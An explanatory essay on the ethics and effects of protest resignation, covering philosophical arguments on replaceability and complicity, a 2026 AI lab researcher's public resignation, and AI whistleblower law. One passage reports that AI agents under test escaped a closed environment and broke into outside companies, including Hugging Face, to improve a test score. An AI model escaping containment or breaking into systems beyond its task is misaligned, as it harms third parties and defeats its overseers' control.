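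Spenkuch and colleagues found no evidence that belonging to the opposition party affected ordinary civil servants' career progression between 1997 and 2019. Public protest seems to have done more harm. The best figures are still Weisband and Franck's from 1975, which suggest that Americans who protested publicly when they resigned were much less likely to regain a senior post than those who left quietly. Nothing comparable exists for recent resigners. According to Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026), no data track where the more than 300,000 people who left the federal government in 2025 have gone. Some took lower-paid jobs in state and local government, others were still unemployed, and a few were running for office as Democrats.

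People who stay suffer too. In Fenizia and Makridis's data, federal workers' life satisfaction also fell and was lowest at the end of 2025. Burnout rose most among those with less than about three years in their jobs. Earlier research that Bolton and colleagues cite found that many officials stayed through the Reagan administration, some resisting its changes and others carrying them out loyally or passively.

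The work can also suffer. Spenkuch and colleagues followed more than 15,000 officials who manage government contracts and compared each official's results under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Under the other party's president, cost overruns rose by about 1% of a contract's original value, or about 6% of the average overrun. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late. The officials' workloads had not changed, and in a separate survey federal employees reported making less effort when the other party held the White House. In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, officials who stay under a hostile president stop developing policy altogether. The contract managers' performance slipped far less, but their work was routine and did not require them to develop policy.

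## If the work goes on anyway, is resigning pointless?

In many of the earlier cases, someone else took over the work. Other contractors took on Project Maven after Google left, and in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model of quitting, a replacement always carries out the policy. This can make it seem that an objector may as well stay.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's paper on the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but uses this excuse to continue. Governments reason this way too. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain stopped supplying arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted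 in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*).

Applied to resignation, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

1. The work will go on whether or not I leave.
2. My replacement will do it no better than I would.
3. Only outcomes count in deciding what I should do.
4. So my leaving would achieve nothing.

Even if the premises are true, they do not give anyone much reason to stay. In the invented example, Ruth is an engineer whose company cut its valve test from ten days to two. If her replacement would do exactly what she does, staying achieves no more than resigning, apart from her salary and whatever good she does with it. Even a fairly weak reason of another kind could then decide whether she should resign.

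### Would the work go on just the same?

A resignation can slow a project even if it doesn't stop it, because a replacement may take months to arrive or need training. Refusals can also make the work more expensive. MacAskill (2013) notes in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that morally controversial jobs often have to pay more because fewer people want them. One refusal adds almost nothing to that cost, but reluctance across a whole profession could add a lot.

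MacAskill also explains how to measure what one worker changes. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week, not ten. The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose Ruth catches six of every ten faulty valves despite the short test, and her replacement would catch four. If she leaves, two more of every ten get through. Her skill is a reason to stay because the danger comes from careless work. But if she were the best designer on a weapons project she thought should not exist, the danger would come from the work succeeding, so her skill would be a reason to leave and she should hope for a slower replacement.

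### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the idea that only outcomes count. He imagined George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The chemist points out that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

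A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Refusing would be worse than pointless, because it would speed up the work he objects to.

Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he knowingly fails to prevent as for what he does himself, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. Williams replied that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He connected this with integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments one takes most seriously. The utilitarian wants George to set aside a conviction that may be central to his life because a rival is keen, but might tell him to refuse if the rival were lazy.

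But Williams thought that integrity could be outweighed. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He gave no rule for telling the two cases apart, but suggested that it might matter that Jim's prisoners are real people standing in front of him. George would be slowing research whose victims, if there are any, are unknown. Integrity therefore matters most when the good someone could do by taking part is small or uncertain.

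MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George, but thinks integrity gives people a reason to refuse only if they have a deep commitment against the work and that commitment does not rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for a relative's capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Similarly, taking the job might serve George's commitment if he wants there to be fewer chemical weapons, but it can't if he is committed to not making them.

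### Is it self-indulgent to want clean hands?

Critics call refusals like George's moral self-indulgence, because he keeps his conscience clear while other people suffer the consequences. Williams thought this begged the question. George could accept the charge only if he treated his revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling, which would count for very little against other people's lives. But his revulsion expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that the judgement is mistaken.

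In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams distinguished someone who cares about what is at stake from someone who cares mainly about his own virtue. He chose not to discuss the related problem of "dirty hands" in politics, so his defence may not cover a minister, who acts for the public.

The charge of self-indulgence does fit some resignations. If Ruth leaves and never warns anyone who could have the valves tested, she has kept her own record clean while the people who work near the valves remain in danger. The charge is much harder to make if she gives up her job and takes the test records to the regulator.

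### Taking part without making a difference

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, or taking part in one that a group commits. If people were complicit only when they changed the outcome, an easily replaced employee could never be complicit.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects that condition. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), he argues that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crew. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of one of his talks, says just as many people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown. Each airman could truthfully say he had made no difference, but he is connected to the deaths in a way that someone who stayed home in Iowa is not, because he set out to do his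 part in the raid.

Employees often answer that their own part is harmless. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses two of Kutz's examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. In the other, Miriam, a pacifist, does research for the Defense Department in a university laboratory and says that she only works in the lab. Kutz considers both complicit. He argues that Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, and that she could not sincerely believe her own excuse. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain. She would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she serves. This is a better test because an untroubled conscience isn't enough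 to pass it.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin do require a causal contribution. But in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they count contributions that only might have made a difference. A back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin's gun works, because hers would have mattered if it had jammed. They call a contribution more central the larger the share of likely ways for the wrong to happen in which it would be necessary. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

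blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

*R* is how responsible the person is, which depends on whether she acts freely and knows what she is doing. *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is how much she contributes and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone acting under complete coercion has an *R* of zero and deserves no blame. An engineer who dislikes the project has an *S* of zero but is still to blame for her contribution. Being easy to replace reduces *C*, but not to zero. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than a calculation.

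So Ruth's replaceability partly excuses her on Lepora and Goodin's view, but not at all on Kutz's. Neither view settles whether she should leave. Lepora and Goodin think a complicit person must justify her part in the wrong, but that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", as quoted in the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*.

Leaving may not end Ruth's complicity either. If customers still rely on certificates she signed, her signature still helps sell the valves after she has gone. She can stop that only by telling customers that she no longer stands behind the certificates, much as a lawyer does in a noisy withdrawal.

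### Staying to moderate

MacAskill's best example of doing good from inside is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the profits to buy the lives of about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that Schindler was right to do this even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number. MacAskill also suggests asking what well-informed people at risk would want, and Schindler's workers would have begged him to stay.

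Few people who stay to moderate an institution are in Schindler's position. He controlled the factories and could count the people he saved. A middle manager usually controls much less and can't tell what would have happened without her. Someone who stays for the salary can say, perhaps sincerely, that she is staying to moderate the institution.

Staying can also change the person who stays, through the small compromises that the writer at Marginal Revolution warned about. Suppose Ruth's company cuts the test by one day at a time. She would resign over a single cut from ten days to two, but she never faces that choice. Each time, she compares the new test with the current one and sees only a small change. After accepting seven days, she also finds it harder to explain why six is intolerable. NASA's managers similarly came to accept damaged booster seals one flight at a time.

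The usual remedy is for people to name their limits before anyone tests them, as the Marginal Revolution post advises officials to do. MacAskill, who worries that well-paid idealists will absorb their colleagues' values, suggests that they announce their intentions widely so that backing down would be embarrassing. Ruth could write down that she will not certify any valve tested for less than seven days, and give a friend outside the company a copy. Neither writer offers evidence of how often people keep such promises. Still, the case for staying is much better for someone who can say what she expects to block and what would make her leave.

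### Why four can do what one cannot

Suppose Ruth's company has ten engineers licensed to certify valves and needs seven of them to ship on time. If up to three resign, shipments continue on time. If a fourth resigns, shipments stop until the company can license someone new. Each of the four could say that her resignation alone would have done nothing, yet together they stopped the shipments.

If five people resign and four would have had the same effect, no single resignation was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) describes a measure that needs three votes and gets four. He argues that each vote is still a cause of the result, because it was one of the votes that together passed the measure.

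That helps divide the credit afterwards, but Ruth has to decide beforehand. Her resignation stops shipments only if exactly three of the other nine engineers also leave. Suppose each of them has a one-in-ten chance of leaving, whatever the others do. There are 84 ways to choose three people from nine, so the chance that exactly three leave is 84 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.5%. Judged only by whether shipments stop, resigning is worth it if stopping them matters to her at least 22 times as much as what she gives up. That is a demanding condition, but stopping shipments of a valve that could kill dozens of people might meet it.

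Her chance of being decisive rises to 27% if each colleague has a 30% chance of leaving, then falls to 0.3% if each has an 80% chance, because enough of them will probably leave without her. A lone objector therefore needs to know what her colleagues think before she can judge whether resigning would be futile.

She may also influence whether her colleagues leave. If she leaves quietly and each colleague's chance of leaving stays at one in ten, there is about a 5% chance that at least three others leave and shipments stop. If she resigns publicly and this raises each colleague's chance to three in ten, the chance that shipments stop rises to about 54%. These numbers are invented, and a public resignation could have the opposite effect if the company punishes her and frightens the others.

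Timing also matters. If the company needs three months to license a replacement, four resignations in one week will leave it short, but four spread over a year may never do so. The engineers could sign a joint resignation letter that takes effect only when a fourth person signs. Nobody would then give up a job for a protest too small to work, and if managers took the letter seriously, nobody might have to leave.

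### When to leave, and when to say why

Preserving one's integrity and avoiding complicity can both justify leaving work that will continue unchanged. These reasons are strongest when the work is seriously wrong and the person can do little to limit the harm by staying. Merely disliking an employer is not enough. Neither reason generally requires publicity. George can keep his integrity without telling a newspaper, and Rotblat stopped taking part in the bomb project even though his colleagues did not know why he had left.

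The case for resigning publicly depends on what other people could do with the information. It is strong if several colleagues are close to resigning, if a regulator does not know about the danger, or if customers still trust the person's earlier work. The person's prominence matters too. Williams noted that an act sets a precedent only if it is public enough and the person is prominent enough, and he thought George was too obscure to influence anyone by his choice. Someone equally obscure, with nothing new to reveal and no colleagues likely to follow, may have good reason to resign but little reason to do it publicly.

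Schindler had good reason not to quit or speak out. He could protect his workers only while he kept his factories and the Nazis did not know what he was doing.

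## What have public resignations from AI labs changed so far?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he asked other AI researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". His resignation reached far more people than earlier ones from frontier AI labs, and senior colleagues publicly backed much of what he said. By December there was no good evidence that the resignation had stopped a training run, changed a company's policy or led to a law. Chief executives called for slower progress within days, and AI companies signed commitments at the White House three weeks later, but both steps had other causes that predated his resignation.

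### What Coxon said

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from an enormous body of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, California time, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the posts to 9 September, possibly because it was already the next day in London. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the day as Monday, but 8 September was a Tuesday.

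Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. The race was to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The labs hoped to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private.

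Coxon made one suggestion, a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models, but did not elaborate on it. Forlini (2026) nevertheless complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what anyone should do.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, because employees must stay six months before it vests. Some people suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to advertise how powerful their models are, and Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. His short stay limited what he could know about Anthropic.

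Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he disclosed no specific wrongdoing, such as a skipped test or broken rule, that a regulator could have investigated. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, could point to a particular seal on the space shuttle's boosters that a regulator could have tested.

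A week later Coxon explained his quarrel with Anthropic in a question-and-answer session on X. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) summarises Business Insider's coverage of the session. Coxon said Anthropic's leaders were wrong to justify their work at the frontier by its consequences, and that if the race was inevitable, they should not take part in it. Anthropic is in much the same position as Bernard Williams's chemist George, who could take a weapons job to keep it from someone worse. Coxon's answer was close to that of Williams, who thought George could rightly refuse the job.

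But he also disputed the facts, saying that Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards self-improving AI because it believed one was inevitable, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator, Sora, to keep up. If he is right, Anthropic sped up the whole race as well as filling a place that a worse company would have taken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the opposite view, telling CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology and disaster would become more likely.

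### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next morning that Hubinger had also said Anthropic had no plan yet.

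Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

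Institutions have usually treated people who resign in protest less kindly. In its official statement, Anthropic said only that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its response was closest to that of the Pentagon, which accepted part of the criticism and carried on after David Parnas resigned.

Coxon's colleagues confirmed what people at the labs believe about the danger, but they did not all endorse his charge of irresponsibility. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best. Their shared belief could still be wrong. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted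 attacks on infrastructure seriously. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he argues that lab employees overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development, because people and computing power will remain bottlenecks.

### Amodei's reply

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

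They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
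- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Coxon had also written that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the workplace chat service. Amodei's first step leaves Anthropic in charge of its own pace, although he asked governments to require the same of its competitors. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh if Anthropic keeps its promise, because evaluators who can watch a model in training could learn much more than those who see only the finished model. Karpf (2026) argues more convincingly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself, least of all under a chief executive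 whose company is winning the race.

### What was already happening that summer

Talk of a slowdown had started well before Coxon left. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

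On 28 July employees of several labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Amodei and Pachocki, both leaders at their labs, signed it, so it was hardly a protest against management, unlike the petition over Project Maven at Google.

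Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing. The count was 1,134 on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the statement's page later showed 1,171. It had passed 1,200 by 29 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August. According to a tally from the first evening, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The tally used employee numbers from LinkedIn.

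One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that the industry might need ways to coordinate. A public resignation can also help establish this, but hundreds of people had already done so without giving up their jobs. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for every company.

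### Why did so many people see it?

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, drew about a million in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these figures, which can include several views by the same person.

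Better-known people had given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%. Others resigned over particular decisions. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, left in February 2026 when the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned the next month over its agreement with the Pentagon.

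One explanation for Coxon's much larger audience is that his colleagues supported him. An outsider could dismiss Coxon as one alarmed young man, but it was harder to dismiss Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the company Coxon had just left. Hubinger replied early enough to help the post spread. But few people would have noticed a reply to an obscure post, so something else was probably already drawing attention to it.

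Lambert gives more weight to the summer's events, arguing that the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive to warnings. This must be part of the answer, because Leike and Sharma had no such events to point to. Yet the July statement appeared only a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach and had far more senior signatories, and Lichtenberg found that it produced no comparable political response. The statement asked for "technical and governance tools" in careful language, while Coxon quit his job and said that the labs were gambling with people's lives, which is much easier to understand and repeat.

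Lichtenberg suggests that hostility to the data centres AI depends on had also prepared the public. Opposition became a majority view around February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. This hostility may explain why politicians were ready to respond. It explains the number of views less well, because someone worried about an electricity bill has no obvious reason to share a post about extinction.

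Chance may have mattered too. People often judge an idea by how often they hear it and how many others seem to accept it, so a post that gets an early lead can keep growing whether or not it is better than its rivals. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call one form of this an availability cascade, and it can amplify true warnings as well as false ones. Coxon had some early help from The Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and from three accounts that cover AI policy, which shared the post within 15 minutes. Lambert considers this ordinary media planning and says nobody involved expected the result.

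These explanations are compatible, and a single case is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. But Amodei's essay cannot have caused the first 100 million views, because it came out four days later.

### What had changed by December 2026?

Coxon's resignation did not stop the conduct he objected to. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one, and there is no sign that his departure interrupted that work. The summer's training pauses came before he left and were responses to the security incidents. Losing one pretraining researcher is unlikely to have delayed a company with more than 5,000 employees for long.

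The best candidate for a later correction is Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation might have prompted it, and he did make Amodei answer him by name on television. But Amodei wrote that the recent acceleration of self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him to slow down. He had also signed the July statement, and paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which would have been hard to arrange from scratch in four days. Amodei's explanation is not conclusive, since he might be reluctant to credit a critic. The resignation may well have brought his essay forward or won it more readers, but he was already moving in that direction.

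Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably to the essay. Altman had said much the same in July. All of these companies also had commercial reasons to look responsible, and a slowdown would suit Anthropic if it preserved Anthropic's lead. That motive can't fully explain the favourable response from executives at companies that were behind, though they too would gain if the leader slowed down.

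Even less evidence connects Coxon with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord came three weeks after the resignation, and the prominent news coverage of AI risk at the time may have made it easier to sign. But the July signatories had asked the government for help, and by then the Trump administration had already been restricting the release of some frontier models for two months. The breach at Hugging Face had given the administration another reason to act. The plan for outside auditors resembles Amodei's plan for evaluators, so Coxon could have had some influence through Amodei, but no public evidence shows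 that he did.

Legislators reacted quickly to Coxon's resignation. According to Lichtenberg, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, and Casar (2026), another member of Congress, had been pressing Anthropic about its security incidents since 10 August. Cruz's remark is therefore better evidence of new attention than Sanders's bill. Congress had not imposed a pause by December.

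A clearer change in company rules followed the 2024 departures, when OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements after the press reported on them. It concerned what people could say after leaving, not how the company trained its models.

Coxon's resignation was most effective at informing outsiders. Hinton had been saying publicly for three years that AI could cause extinction, but it was new for a named head of alignment science to put a number on the risk and say that his company had no plan, as Hubinger did in reply to a post that millions of people were reading. Hubinger could have said this without a resignation, but Coxon's gave him the occasion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether Coxon could have done more good by raising his concerns inside the company. He probably could not have, because his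 superiors already shared his view of the danger, much as State Department officials had known about their staff's objections over Bosnia.

Coxon did more than end his own participation, because outsiders learned something. Sharma's resignation came closer to doing only that. His letter, which Business Today (2026) called cryptic, drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and gave outsiders little they could act on.

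Some departures have strengthened another lab. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and set up a company they presented as more responsible (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Leike was working there by the time he signed the July statement. Albert Hirschman thought that this kind of movement between firms could keep them from noticing a problem. If Coxon is right that Anthropic sped up the race, its founders' departure from OpenAI may have worsened the problem it was meant to solve.

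Investors do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, the most any company had raised this way, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics had published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates.

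## Which conditions behind the precedents exist at AI labs?

Researchers at frontier AI labs can speak more freely than Joseph Rotblat could in 1944, and some are harder to replace than most of the engineers and officials who resigned in earlier cases. But the law protects only some researchers, they have no professional duty to explain why they leave, and their main worry is a forecast that no regulator can test. The table compares the settings as of early December 2026.

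| Condition | Earlier settings | AI labs | Does it exist there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to speak | Security officers silenced Rotblat; British ministers could explain themselves in Parliament | Confidentiality contracts, and shares that staff lose if they leave early | Largely, for opinions; less for facts |
| Legal protection | Thiokol's engineers depended on Congress to step in; auditors have legal immunity for some reports | California and the EU protect some reports; no federal law covers AI staff specifically | Partly |
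| Receiving body | The SEC for auditors; courts and Congress in Watergate | The EU's AI Office can investigate; American bodies have weak or unclear powers | Partly |
| Professional duty | Auditors and lawyers must sometimes withdraw or report | No licence, binding code or duty to withdraw | No |
| Evidence | Test results and memos about a particular part | Records of some incidents, but only forecasts of catastrophe | For incidents only |
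| Leverage | Employers could replace most people quickly | Scarce researchers with rival offers, but AI does a growing share of the work | For a few people, for now |

### Contracts and shares in place of secrecy

Security officers kept Rotblat quiet with the threat of arrest, while OpenAI relied on the threat of financial loss. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity he had already earned, and he refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million.

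Vox reported the terms that May. The agreement also forbade people to disclose that it existed, so outsiders could not know that former staff had to avoid criticising OpenAI to keep their equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless that promise was mutual.

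Kokotajlo's refusal was strong evidence that he meant what he said. The dispute also led OpenAI to change its rules, but only under pressure from press coverage, since the law gave him little protection. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they complained that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns.

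Confidentiality agreements may now matter more than non-disparagement agreements. A former employee can call her lab reckless, but she may break her contract if she describes the test result that convinced her. A regulator would learn more from that result than from her opinion.

### Who may tell whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some employees pass on such facts. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed that line by late January, so the law's reach over other labs was then uncertain. Its protections work as follows:

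- Any employee may report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself. Examples are a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a serious incident.
- Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law.
- That danger must come from a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be that the model will give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. An employee can report the risk before any of this has happened.
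- Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate.

SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to block these reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop a covered employee from writing to the attorney general. But the law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, as Jacob Coxon did. He also worked on training models, so he might not have counted as a covered employee.

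SB 53 does not protect contractors, though labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but legislators removed that protection, according to a California Assembly analysis.

California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) also requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This would make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning, as a Thiokol manager did when he stamped Roger Boisjoly's memo "company private".

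If a company punishes someone for a protected report, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many plausible warnings. If an OpenAI engineer had foreseen that a model under test would break into Hugging Face, as happened in July, her warning would have met the definition only if she could show that more than 50 people or $1 billion of property were at risk. Otherwise, she would have needed to show that OpenAI was breaking a law.

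Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to argue for a federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

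Neither had become law by mid-October. The full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's original bill. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules but would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Depending on the final wording, employees could lose some of California's protections in exchange.

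The European Union offers a clearer place to report. Anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The Commission's AI Office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office has had formal powers to investigate these companies and enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, though it prefers to start with technical discussions.

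Since the same date, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch write that this protection extends to contractors and former workers, and to public disclosure in some urgent cases. But it covers only people whose contracts come under EU law, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Most researchers in San Francisco can therefore send a report to the AI Office but cannot rely on EU law to protect them if their employer finds out.

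American authorities are less prepared to act. LawAI says that California's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make the companies change what they are doing. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, who should at least help it understand the information it receives.

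### What would an exit notice require?

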